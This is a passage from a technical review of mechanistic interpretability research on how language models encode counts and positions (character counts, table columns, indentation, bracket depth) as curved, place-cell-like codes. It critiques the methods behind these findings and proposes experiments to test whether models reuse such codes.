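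However, dictionaries don't represent every quantity with single-bump features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that most of its dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B learn some features that respond to years spaced ten apart. The shape of a tuning curve therefore depends partly on the model's representation. If Claude's count code had a strong short period, a dictionary could have revealed it.

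### Would a larger dictionary cut the curve more finely?

If dictionaries lower their loss by adding tiles, the number of tiles might depend more on the dictionary's size than on the model. Michaud and colleagues treated this as a problem of dividing a limited number of features among the structures in the data. They assumed that the ith most common structure has frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that giving it n features reduces its loss to n^(−β). This α is unrelated to the threshold above.

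If the exponent β is larger than α, extra tiles soon stop being useful, and a bigger dictionary uses its new features for rarer structures. If β is smaller, the common structures keep taking up new features. In a simulation with a single structure of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million different structures.

All the points in the circle experiment are the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let this distance vary, which they consider more realistic, the dictionaries stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A varying distance may also describe Claude better, because Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of the count vector as the model's confidence in its estimate.

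For a curve in six dimensions, two features per dimension would give 12, close to the ten features in Claude. The agreement may be a coincidence. A pair of features for opposite directions along an axis would split the curve between them. If the curve bends back and forth, one feature could be active over several separate ranges, but each of Claude's count features is active over only one. Claude's curve is also rippled, and Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how ripples would affect their results.

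In response to this work, Gurnee and colleagues reported that three dictionaries of different sizes had given them very similar ranges, and that the features' directions showed similar patterns of ringing. They concluded that the curve has a "canonical" division and that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues feared doesn't occur here.

Larger dictionaries can still divide the features in another way, through feature splitting, as with the three Claude features that differ only in how they respond to the line width. Such a split adds information about a second quantity without changing the ranges of counts, so the number of count features depends partly on whether one counts these variants separately.

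The agreement among the three dictionaries is good evidence against an effect of dictionary size. It is weaker evidence against an effect of the training method, because all three could share the same bias towards local ranges.

Bhalla and colleagues examined this bias more broadly and distinguished two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. It can "capture" the curve with a small group of features that spans the space around it and is active at every point, or it can tile the curve with different features active in different places. Claude's ten features tile the curve, since for most counts only two or three are active.

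The researchers first created artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, helices and line segments, and trained dictionaries that allowed different numbers of features to be active at once. The dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, they broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, they spread each shape over many redundant features. The data were the same each time, so these differences came from a setting the researchers chose.

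Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, varying their size and sparsity. The dictionaries tiled the curves with overlapping, partly redundant features rather than capturing them compactly, and different types placed the boundaries between the days of the week differently.

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that two training runs could produce different, equally valid tilings of the same curve. On a circle, for example, rotating all the tiles together gives an equally good solution. Character counts have a beginning, which removes the freedom to rotate and could explain why the three dictionaries trained on Claude agree. If so, dictionaries should agree less on cyclic quantities, such as the time of day.

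Selecting features by their tuning curves is another source of bias, because researchers have to choose the quantity first. Bhalla and colleagues developed a way to find families of features without choosing one. They record only whether each feature is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit the probability of each combination as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature is on by itself. The link Jᵢⱼ is positive when two features tend to be on together and negative when they tend to exclude each other. Features that capture a curve together have positive links, while features that tile separate parts of it have negative ones. Grouping strongly linked features recovered known families for temperature, colour and political bias. If the method also grouped the count features in Claude or Gemma, this would show that they form a family without anyone first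 sorting them by count.

### The evidence that needs no dictionary

Much of the evidence from Claude does not depend on any dictionary. The curve comes from plain averages of the activation vectors, and the substitution and ablation tests used only those averages. The model therefore relies on the information in these directions, however a dictionary divides them.

The 150-way classifier provides a second description of the same code. Each of its outputs responds most to one count, as expected, because Gurnee and colleagues trained it to do so. The outputs also respond to wider ranges at higher counts, as the dictionary features do, and they show ringing. These two properties are more informative because the classifier wasn't trained to produce them. Widening and ringing therefore don't depend on the rules of sparse dictionaries. The code also has few dimensions under this method, since six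 principal components capture 82% of the variance among the 150 probe directions.

The boundary heads are further evidence. Their query and key matrices align counts with line widths, and because these matrices are part of the model, a bias in a dictionary could not produce this alignment.

All of this evidence can be explained without ten separate units, by a model that represents the count as a position on a continuous curve. In that case, the tiles are a convenient way for researchers to describe the curve. The comparison with place cells is therefore stronger for the code as a whole, in which only nearby counts have similar vectors, than for any single feature.

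Changing one feature at a time would not show whether the tiles are real. Bhalla and colleagues point out that pushing an activation along one feature's direction moves it off the curve, to a point that may not correspond to any count. Moving it between the average activations for different values keeps it closer to the curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, such moves, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's outputs smoothly.

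The neurons in the multilayer perceptrons would be a better place to look for real units, because each applies its own nonlinear function to its input and so has a tuning curve without a trained dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues did not include these neurons in their analysis of counting. If individual neurons responded to limited, overlapping ranges of counts, Claude would have a place-like code in the same sense as the hippocampus. Otherwise, the ten tiles would more likely be a product of the dictionary.

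## What evidence would show that a model reuses the code?

Showing that a model reuses its count code requires separate tests for reuse of the shape, the parts and the computation. Finding place-like features for a second quantity would not be enough, because the dictionary may have created them, and two codes can look alike without having anything else in common.

### Shape, parts and computation

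Suppose a model tracks how many minutes have passed in a log. If it represents the minutes on a rippled curve like the one for characters, but in separate directions, the two codes share only a shape. Removing the character count from the model's activations would then leave the minutes intact. Sharing only a shape would suggest that training produced similar codes twice because each had to fit many values into few dimensions.

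If the same features, neurons or attention heads serve both quantities, damaging them should worsen performance on both tasks. Sharing directions has a drawback, because Claude represents a character count on nearly every token, including tokens where it may also have to represent another quantity. If both quantities used exactly the same vectors, the model could not distinguish the character count from the other number.

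If the model reused the same computation, it would build up each quantity, align its representation with that of a limit, and compare the two. It could do this for a quantity of minutes using different attention heads and different directions from those it uses for counting text.

Two codes can have the same shape but use different directions in a model's activations. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 12B on additions and subtractions, given either as text or as an image. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace of the activations so that copying its contents from one prompt to another also carries over the answer. When they applied a subspace trained on text to images, or the reverse, it recovered 53.2% of the effect of a subspace trained on the format being tested. Recovery rose to 91.4% after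 they fitted a rotation and a change of scale between the two. The formats therefore share a shape more fully than they share directions. Because the researchers supplied the rotation, the result doesn't show that the model itself converts one format into the other.

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports a similar pattern across number tasks, with separate subspaces that linear maps can largely convert into one another. A general linear map is weaker evidence of a common shape than a rotation, because it can also stretch and flatten. With enough dimensions, it can turn any arrangement of points into any other, so researchers have to test the map on values they did not use to fit it.

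The shape of a representation also doesn't show which computation the model uses. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it computes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating half a turn around the circle. When they copied the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In layer 18, 28 neurons perform most of the computation for plain addition, and subsets of them do so for months, weekdays and hours. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. These tasks share neurons and a computation even though their circles have different lengths, and the circle for the answer appears only several layers after the addition.

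Two codes can use the same components without arranging them in the same way. In the rats that navigated by sound, many of the same neurons represented both pitch and place, but in largely unrelated ways.

### What four codes predict

Before asking whether a model reuses the place-like code, researchers have to establish that the second quantity has one. For 50 values, the four codes make these predictions:

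| Code | Tuning curves | Similarity between values, after subtracting the mean | Components | Replacing 42 with 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | Rise or fall steadily | 1 on the same side of the mean, −1 on opposite sides | 1 | Small step along one direction |
| Place-like | One bump each, with peaks across the range | High for neighbours, then low, possibly with ringing | A few | Small changes in two or three units |
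| Periodic | Rows of evenly spaced bumps | Rises again at regular distances | Up to 2 per period | Every circle turns, the fastest by the largest angle |
| One direction per value | A spike at one value | About −0.02 for every pair | 49 | One unit switches off and another switches on |

Replacing the whole representation of 42 with that of 43 should make the model treat 42 as 43 under all four codes, so a successful replacement doesn't show which code the model uses. Partial replacements are more informative. In the periodic code with periods of 3, 4 and 5, copying only the last remainder of 43 into the code for 42 gives (0, 2, 3), the code for 18. In the place-like code with peaks ten apart, the estimate is an average of the peaks weighted by activity, and copying only the activity of the unit that peaks at 45 from the code for 43 moves it from 42 to 42.3.

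### Reading the quantity in new contexts

The weakest test is whether a probe can read the quantity in contexts it has not seen, and many probes fail it. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for count-like codes in three open models. Their probes for the nesting depth of brackets were at least 99% accurate on the training data but only 53% to 57% on new data. They suspect that the probes learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth.

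A probe can decode information that never affects the model's answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 in equal proportions, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen base models nearly always answered 1, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

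Yet linear probes on the word's last token recover the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Datta and colleagues used different words for training and testing, so the probes could not succeed by memorising words. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, but still well above the model's own accuracy. Datta and colleagues found no attention heads that specialised in carrying the count to that position.

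Datta and colleagues also argue that late layers actively suppress the correct answer. They converted each layer's activations into probabilities for the next token and found that the last layers widened the gap between the model's answer and the correct one. However, they measured this only on prompts the model got wrong, which guaranteed that the final gap would favour a wrong answer. Their patching experiment offers some separate support. They copied the output of one head in Qwen's last layer from a normal prompt into a prompt with a changed word or letter, which lowered the model's preference for the original answer.

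Whether or not suppression is the cause, the models could still answer incorrectly when the count was readable. Similarly, if a probe could read elapsed minutes, it would be unclear whether the model uses that value until researchers tied it to something the model does.

### Peaks inside the range

Tuning curves can rule out a single line. A dictionary feature's activity is roughly

f(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

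where w is a direction and b a constant. If x moves along a straight line as the quantity grows, f can only rise or only fall, so its highest value is at one end of the range. A peak in the interior means that the activations bend.

Even a gently curved representation can produce one peak inside the range, rather than at either end. In a place-like code, each feature should have a single bump, and the peaks should together cover the range. A large dictionary will contain some features that peak at a given value, such as 37, by chance, so researchers should select features on half the data and plot their tuning curves on the other half.

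Features that peak at the lowest value are particularly weak evidence that a model reuses the code. Bassi and Tomar found four features in Gemma-2-2B that ranked among the top 20 for more than one of their tasks, but all four responded mainly to a value of zero, and they describe these as features for the beginning of a structure. Such a feature could serve several tasks without representing the model's progress through any of them.

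### Token identity and position

A quantity can also be readable because it correlates with a simpler feature. Deeply nested brackets contain different characters from shallow ones, and more time has usually passed by later points in a text. To separate the quantity from the simpler feature, each value of the quantity should appear with many different tokens and at many positions. A stricter version reverses the correlation in the test data, so that relying on the simpler feature gives the wrong answer.

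In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed models two timestamped conversations and asked which response had taken longer to generate. When the longer response had also taken longer, Llama-3.1-8B was right in 76.8% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 80.9%. When the longer response had taken less time, their accuracy fell to 47.7% and 26.8%. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, stayed above 99%. So in the smaller models, a probe for elapsed time could easily be detecting text length instead.

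### Moving along the curve

The next test is whether the model's behaviour changes gradually as researchers move the activation through the code. If the code is curved, the result depends on the path they take. In the five-dimensional code for 150 counts on a circle, for example, 30 and 105 are on opposite sides. The midpoint between their vectors has an inner product of 0.6 with each of them, but about −0.2 with the vector for 67, the count halfway between. A straight path would therefore make the model jump from values near 30 to values near 105, while a path along the curve would take it through the counts between them.

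The two routes barely differ over short distances. For example, the midpoint between 42 and 72 is closer to 57 than to either end. So the test needs values that are far apart and an output that shows which value the model is using.

Experiments with weekdays and ages fit this prediction. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found ordered changes along the curve and jumps along the straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* found that straight paths distorted a distribution that a model had inferred. This test shows that the model uses a curved code for one quantity, but not that it reuses that code for another quantity.

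### Transfer between tasks

The strongest tests intervene with parts taken from one task and measure behaviour in the other. For a subspace, Juan and colleagues calculate the recovery as

τ = (reused − random) / (native − random)

Each term is the share of interventions that produce the intended answer. "Reused" is the subspace from the other task, "native" is one trained on the task itself, and "random" is a random subspace of the same size. Suppose interventions on these subspaces succeed 56%, 80% and 32% of the time, respectively. The reused subspace then appears to do 70% as well as the native one, but τ is only 0.5 because a random subspace would have produced much of that success.

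Random subspaces can change many of a model's answers. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) trained an eight-dimensional subspace on hypothetical statements and applied it to statements about other times, beliefs and fictional worlds. The trained subspace transferred well, but random subspaces of the same size also changed 28% to 38% of the answers.

To show that a model reuses the code, an experiment has to measure the model's behaviour. Bassi and Tomar replaced three directions of each code with those from a different value, and probe accuracy fell sharply. They note that this doesn't show whether the model's own output depends on those directions.

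Lists of shared heads need a baseline too. Bassi and Tomar listed the 20 heads that most rearranged each quantity and found that pairs of tasks shared between zero and eight heads. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about two. Eight is more than chance, but some heads may rearrange everything. Their score also leaves out the head's keys, so it can't show that a head compares two quantities. Removing a head and scoring both tasks would be a much stronger test.

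Activations from two tasks may also look alike just before the output because the tasks have the same possible answers. Juan and colleagues controlled for this by dividing each 22-dimensional subspace into nine directions that affect the choice of the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on it. The code for numbers still matched across formats and operations in the 13 directions, so the similarity did not come only from preparing the same digit.

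### How much overlap would chance produce?

Researchers can also measure how much two subspaces overlap. If a₁ to a₆ and b₁ to b₆ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

overlap = (1/6) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²

This measure is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector has on average 1/4096 of its squared length along any given direction. For two random six-dimensional subspaces, the measure therefore averages 6/4096, or about 0.15%.

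This baseline is too lenient because a language model's activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions. If nearly all the variation lay evenly in 200 directions, two random subspaces within them would overlap by 6/200, or 3%. An overlap of 2% would then be below chance, even though it is about 14 times the simple baseline. A better control draws random subspaces from the leading principal components of the activations, as Juan and colleagues did for their recovery score. In another test, they tried to identify a number among 20 candidates by matching its activation across conditions. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, but random 13-dimensional subspaces reached 38.3% and the learned ones reached 75.5%.

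The overlap also needs an upper reference point. Estimating the count subspace twice, from different texts, would show how much overlap to expect when the code is the same.

Even a large overlap doesn't show that both tasks use the shared directions. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) divided overlapping subspaces into shared and private parts and intervened on each. Effects often carried over between categories through the shared part, but the amount of overlap did not determine the size or direction of the effect. The effect depended instead on how well a category's directions lined up with those that determined the model's decision.

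### A worked design: minutes in a log

Elapsed time in a log would make a good test because it has nothing to do with layout, but the task can closely parallel line breaking. The log could record a pump that runs in cycles. Each cycle begins with a "start" entry, and every later entry gives a time, then the status "ok" or "stop", then a short note. The pump stops at the first entry at or after a fixed limit, which ranges from 30 to 90 minutes in steps of five. Researchers would study 90 elapsed times, from 1 to 90 minutes.

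The log doesn't include the limit, so the model has to infer it from several earlier cycles, as it infers the line width from earlier lines. If the pump was "ok" after 38 minutes and stopped at 43, the limit must be between 39 and 43 minutes. After reading the time in a new entry, the model should predict the status, favouring "stop" if the elapsed time has reached the limit and "ok" if it hasn't.

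The log comes in two formats, one with clock times, such as "14:37", and one with the gap since the previous entry, such as "6 min later". With gaps, the model has to add up small numbers since the last "start", much as Claude adds up token lengths since the last newline. With clock times, it can subtract the starting time. A code that appears in both formats is unlikely to come from particular digits.

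The text includes several controls. Cycles start at random clock times, so how long the pump has been running can't be read from the digits. Notes vary in length, and some logs have mostly short gaps while others have mostly long ones. A given elapsed time can therefore follow few or many tokens and entries. The time comes at the start of the line and always has the same width, so the character count there is constant within each format. The answer is a word, not a newline, so any overlap with line breaking can't come from preparing the same output.

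Llama-3.1-8B would be a natural first choice. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and removing its count directions disrupts its line breaks. But given Wang and colleagues' results, it may not track time well enough to predict the stops. If it can't, the researchers should switch to a larger open model and first map how that model represents character count, because failure at the task would not be evidence for or against reuse.

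To test the shape, researchers would average the activations for each minute in both formats and plot tuning curves and similarities at every layer. They would then move the elapsed time along the curve from 10 to 80 minutes in logs with different limits. At the halfway point, 45 minutes, the model should predict "stop" for limits up to 45 and "ok" for limits of 50 or more. They would need several limits because from a single choice between "ok" and "stop" they could not tell whether the model had passed through 45 or jumped from 10 to 80.

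To test for shared parts, researchers would use the character-count subspace to swap elapsed times between logs and calculate τ. They would also remove the heads that detect the end of a line and measure the effect on the pump's stops, then remove the heads that detect the pump's stops and measure the effect on line endings. They would test the model on an unrelated task, such as copying a word, to check whether removing the heads damages it in general. As a positive control, the count subspace from prose should transfer to comments in source code. If it doesn't, the method can't detect sharing.

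To test the computation, researchers would examine heads that attend from the current time to earlier "stop" entries. Heads equivalent to the boundary heads that Gurnee and colleagues found would have scores that peak a fixed number of minutes before the limit, whatever the limit is, and that number would differ between heads. Replacing the elapsed time should shift the attention and the predicted status together.

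| Kind of reuse | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape | Single bumps with peaks from 1 to 90 minutes in both formats, and graded behaviour along the curve | The model predicts stops well, but the code that controls them is a single line, repeats at regular intervals, or gives each minute its own direction |
| Same parts | τ well above zero, or removing the same heads harms both tasks but not copying | τ near zero, and removing heads harms only the task they came from, although the positive control works |
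| Same computation | Heads align elapsed time with the limit at fixed offsets, and changing the elapsed time changes their attention and the prediction | The model predicts stops well, but by a method that doesn't align the two quantities |

With the clock format, the model could instead add the limit to the starting time, conclude that the pump is due to stop at 14:52, and compare each new time with that, so it would never need the elapsed minutes. This shortcut isn't available when the log gives only gaps, so tests using the two formats could lead to different conclusions about what the model computes.

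A model could also use the same computation on a code with a different shape. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds hours using periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so it might store minutes in a periodic code too. A rotation can shift a periodic code just as it shifts a place-like one, so attention heads could still rotate the representation of the minutes to align with that of the limit.

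## Do other positions in a text, such as table columns and indentation, get the same code?

A token can be in the third column of a table, two levels deep in indented code, or inside five open brackets. A model could plausibly represent these positions with the same code it uses for character counts, because it has to track both in many of the same documents.

### Table rows and columns in Claude

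In a Markdown table, each row is a line of text and vertical bars separate the cells. A model can predict a cell better with information about its column, since one column may hold names and another prices. Gurnee and colleagues used 20 synthetic tables to find two families of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active on the separators. One family responds to particular rows and the other to particular columns.

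Gurnee and colleagues then trained probes for each row and column index on larger tables. The similarities between the probes showed ringing. In three principal components, each set of probes traced a curve like the seam of a baseball, as the simulated points had in three dimensions. The shape of the count code therefore seems to recur for row and column indices. But they did not remove or replace either code, or the features for how early the previous line ended, to see whether Claude's predictions changed.

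The column code could come partly from the character count. If every cell is about eight characters wide, the bar after the fifth cell always falls at a count of about 45, so a column probe could be detecting the count. Tables with cells of very different widths would distinguish column from character count. Row indices don't have this problem, because the character count restarts on every line, but a row probe could be detecting position in the whole text, since later rows come later.

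A column index, like the character count, counts up from the last newline. The attention heads that add up token lengths could in principle add one for each separator instead. Gurnee and colleagues did not trace how Claude computes the column, so their evidence supports only the claim that the two codes have the same shape.

### Token position in GPT-2

Researchers found a curved code for position before anyone studied line breaks. OpenAI's GPT-2 learns a vector for each of its 1,024 input positions and adds it to the token's own vector. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) plotted these vectors for nine versions of the model and found a clear helix in all but gpt2-xl. In the smallest model, three components captured about 90% of the variance. The first and last positions were outliers, and in OpenAI's versions the first 100 or so positions partly used other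 dimensions.

Three components capture about 83% of the variance of a random path, so the 90% is not remarkable by itself. The similarity between position vectors rises and falls periodically with distance, which is better evidence for real turns. In a post, Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of these vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. The model can therefore normalise the vectors without losing much information, as the argument about resolution suggests.

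However, a helix with several turns can't support a full place-like code. A feature with activity max(0, w · x + b) reaches a peak on every turn of the helix, and these peaks are either equally high or grow steadily towards one end. A threshold can isolate the first or last peak but not a middle one. The curve would have to bend into more dimensions for a feature to have a single peak in the middle of the range.

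GPT-2's helix resembles a periodic code more than a place-cell-like one, with a slow drift that distinguishes one turn from the next. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that found neurons and dictionary features with periodic responses to token position. Gibson notes that modern models no longer add position vectors as GPT-2 does, so they could not reuse the helix itself, though it is a precedent for a curved code.

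### Four tasks in three open models

Bassi and Tomar ran the broadest test of whether the count code extends to other positions, using four tasks on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Three of the tasks concern layout. The fourth, on the size of written numbers, produced no orderly code.

At each layer, they trained probes on 4,000 labelled tokens and tested them on 1,000 others. They also averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among these averages.

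| Quantity | Values | Texts | Best test accuracy in each model | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 3,000, half synthetic and half from code | 52.5–57.3% | 1 |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 2,000 synthetic tables | 98.3–99.6% | 1 |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | The same tables | 74.6–82.1% | 3–4 in Gemma, 1 in Qwen |
| Indentation | 0 to 5 levels of four spaces | 3,000 samples of Python code | 94.3–94.7% | 2–3 |

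Bassi and Tomar conclude that clean one-dimensional codes with place-cell-like features appear when the model can compute the value from the token itself. They put bracket depth and table columns in this group. They believe table rows and indentation require the model to combine information from several positions. When the model has to do this, the code takes up more dimensions and attention heads have to build it.

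This conclusion, which would limit the count code, is doubtful because character count, the clearest example of a place-like code, depends on every token since the last newline. The evidence for the other cases also has several problems.

### A straight line is not the count code

The values in a one-dimensional code can lie along a straight line or along a curve that bends through several dimensions, as Claude's character counts do. Bassi and Tomar describe the codes for bracket depth and table columns as replicating Claude's curve because one component captures more than 90% of the variance.

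That result suggests a different code, because averages with more than 90% of their variance in one component lie close to a straight line, unless a single outlier accounts for the figure. By comparison, a random path has only about 61% of its variance in its first component.

The columns in the two studies may still follow the same code. Nine columns could cover only a short section of a curve, and short sections of most curves look straight. Claude's ringing appeared in larger tables. Running the open models on tables with 40 or 60 columns would show whether their averages start to bend.

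### How one outlier can imitate a line

The one-component result for bracket depth may not mean that the depths lie along a line. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the vector for depth 0 differs from them. Bassi and Tomar read this as confirming a one-dimensional code with one outlier, but the outlier alone could produce the dominant component.

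An example with eleven points shows this. Each depth from 1 to 10 has a vector of length one, perpendicular to the other nine. These ten depths have no order, since each is equally far from all the others. Depth 0 lies ten units from the origin, in an eleventh perpendicular direction. The squared distances of the eleven points from their mean add up to 100, of which 91 comes from the gap between depth 0 and the centre of the other ten, and only 9 from differences among the ten.

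The first principal component accounts for 91% of the variance, which passes the test for a clean one-dimensional code. If the same vector, 20 units long in another direction, is added to all eleven points, depths 1 to 10 have cosine similarities of 0.998 with one another and 0.89 with depth 0. The principal components stay the same because principal component analysis subtracts the mean.

Researchers could check for this by leaving out depth 0 and recomputing the components. In the example, the first component's share would fall from 91% to 11%. If the real depths lie in order along a line, that share should stay high.

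### Unusually large activations

Outliers of this kind are common in language models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied "massive activations", which are values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual that appear on a few tokens. In Qwen3-4B, they appear on the first token at layer 7 and persist through the following layers. Qwen3-4B doesn't put a special start token before the text, so the affected token is an ordinary part of the input.

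This might explain one of Bassi and Tomar's stranger results. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, the first component's share for table rows and indentation jumps to nearly 100%, while in the Gemma models it stays at 45% to 65%. They attribute this difference to the models' architectures. The jump also conflicts with their statement that indentation needs two or three components in all three models.

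A table's first token belongs to row 0, and code samples often start at indentation level 0, so the average for zero would include tokens with massive activations. If even one token in a hundred at level 0 has a vector 1,000 times the usual length, it moves the average for that level by about ten times the usual length. The averages for the other levels don't change, so nearly all the variance is between level 0 and the other levels.

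Bassi and Tomar did not report a test without these tokens. Such a test can give a very different result. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one component in Llama-3.1-8B accounted for 97% of the variance across individual tokens, but only 3% after they left out the first position.

Leaving out the first position was not enough in Qwen-2.5-7B, a relative of the model that Bassi and Tomar used, where the share stayed at 99.7%. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that punctuation and newlines, which are both common in code, can also acquire massive activations. Excluding tokens by the length of their vectors would be safer than excluding them by position.

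### Can a model read bracket depth from the token?

A bracket's depth depends on how many earlier brackets are still open, but an opening bracket has the same entry in the model's lookup table whether it is the first or the fifth. This conflicts with Bassi and Tomar's claim that the token's identity encodes the bracket's depth, so the lookup table already places it correctly.

In the lookup table, the averages for different depths can still differ because the mix of tokens differs. In the string "([{}])", the depths after each token are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Labelled this way, a pure bracket sequence has only closing brackets at depth 0, only opening brackets at its deepest level, and both in between. Depth 0 would therefore have a distinct average even in a model that could not count brackets. In Bassi and Tomar's synthetic sequences, every closing bracket is round, whatever type it closes,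 which makes closing brackets even easier to recognise.

This fits with their probes being much less accurate on new tokens than on training tokens. Accuracy on new tokens was still well above the 9% expected from guessing evenly among eleven depths, but much of it could come from the mix of tokens.

A circuit in another model shows how a transformer can compute nesting depth from context. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to follow. One task was to decide whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal that marks opening brackets evenly over the preceding tokens, and stores the average as the size of a single number in the residual stream. A second head is active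 only if that number is large enough, and then raises the probability of two closing brackets.

This is the single-line code, not the place-like one, and the value comes from many tokens. Performance dropped severely when Gao and colleagues removed the parts of the circuits they had found, but not when they removed everything else.

Averaging can also make a long nested list look like a short flat one, because two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in 10. Gao and colleagues found that the model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A crude estimate is enough when a model only has to distinguish one level from two, so this task creates little need for a finely divided curve.

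Some bracket tasks don't require the nesting depth. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models to close brackets of 20 to 40 types. Choosing the right closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, not on how many others surround it. Probes could partly recover the depth, but removing the directions they used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Hiding the matching opening bracket from an attention head cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while hiding a random token cut it by about one point.

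Sharma and colleagues also found that attention to the matching bracket depends partly on the depth directions. Their models had only two layers with one head each, so larger models may treat depth differently.

### Columns and indentation don't fit the explanation either

Every column of a Markdown table uses the same vertical bar, so a separator can't show which column it is in. The contents of a cell might, if one column always holds dates and another always holds names. A probe could then reach 99% accuracy by detecting the type of content. Changing which column holds each type from table to table would remove this clue.

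Behavioural evidence also suggests that models don't simply read the column from the token. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three models 256-cell tables. The models had to find the row with a given value in one named column and return that row's value from another named column.

With 64 rows and 4 columns, the models scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher when the text listed the table row by row. With 4 rows and 64 columns, they scored 35 to 59 points higher when the text listed the table column by column, with each header beside its values. In the row-by-row format, wrong answers tended to come from the correct row but the wrong column. In that format, a model has to match a cell's position in its row to a header's position in the header row, many tokens earlier.

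Matching table cells to their column headers would be a good task for finding out whether models use the count code's computation elsewhere. In line-break prediction, a boundary head aligns the character count with the line width at a small offset. A head that matched cells to headers would align two column indices with no offset, and changing the model's representation of a cell's column index should make the head attend to a different header.

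Indentation poses the opposite problem for Bassi and Tomar's explanation. Many tokenisers encode a run of spaces as one token, which at the start of a line gives the indentation level directly. The model can copy that level to later tokens on the line with a single step of attention. Indentation should therefore be easier to read from a token than bracket depth, but its code is less tidy.

### Small ranges and features at the ends

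Even with perfect data, researchers could learn little about the code for 150 character counts from six levels of indentation. The averages for six levels span at most five dimensions. With only six points, a smooth curve is hard to distinguish from a loose arrangement, and there are few steps over which similarity could fall, turn negative and rise again.

The evidence for place-like features comes from sparse dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each quantity, Bassi and Tomar took the 20 features whose activity varied most across its values and called a feature "selective" if its peak was more than three times its mean. At the layer with the most selective features, Gemma-2-2B had 15 for bracket depth, 7 for indentation, and 8 for table rows, while Gemma-2-9B had 9, 8, and 10.

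If the mean is taken over the tuning curve, this threshold works against the features that a place-like code for indentation should contain. For example, a feature with an activity of 1 at level 2, 0.5 at levels 1 and 3, and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 1/3 over six levels. Its peak is exactly three times the mean, so it fails. A feature with an activity of 1 at level 0, 0.5 at level 1, and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 1/4 and passes. The threshold therefore favours features at the ends of the range. With 150 counts, the same threshold would accept a feature that is equally active across 49 of them.

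Most of the selective features for indentation and table rows respond to values at the ends, such as level 0 or row 0. For bracket depth, Bassi and Tomar mention features that peak at specific depths, but the three features whose tuning curves they show are a detector for depth 0, one that rises steadily, and one that peaks at the greatest depth. A model that encodes depth along a straight line can produce all three. Curves that peak at depths such as 3, 5 and 7 would be better evidence of a place-cell-like code.

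They also claim that all three models have place-like features for table columns. But they report no feature counts for columns, and they had no dictionary for Qwen3-4B, so the claim has no direct support for that model.

### What patching showed

For their patching test, Bassi and Tomar chose the three directions in which the averages differed most. When they replaced a token's components along these directions with those from a token with a different value, probe accuracy fell by 65 to 83 percentage points for columns, 58 to 69 for rows, 49 to 67 for indentation and 26 to 42 for bracket depth. Replacing the components along three random directions changed accuracy by at most one point.

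Much of this contrast follows from the choice of directions. The averages for six indentation levels span only five dimensions, so the three leading directions must contain at least 60% of the variance among them. Three random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, contain about 0.13% of the squared length of a typical vector. A probe that distinguishes the levels therefore has to rely far more on the leading directions than on the random ones.

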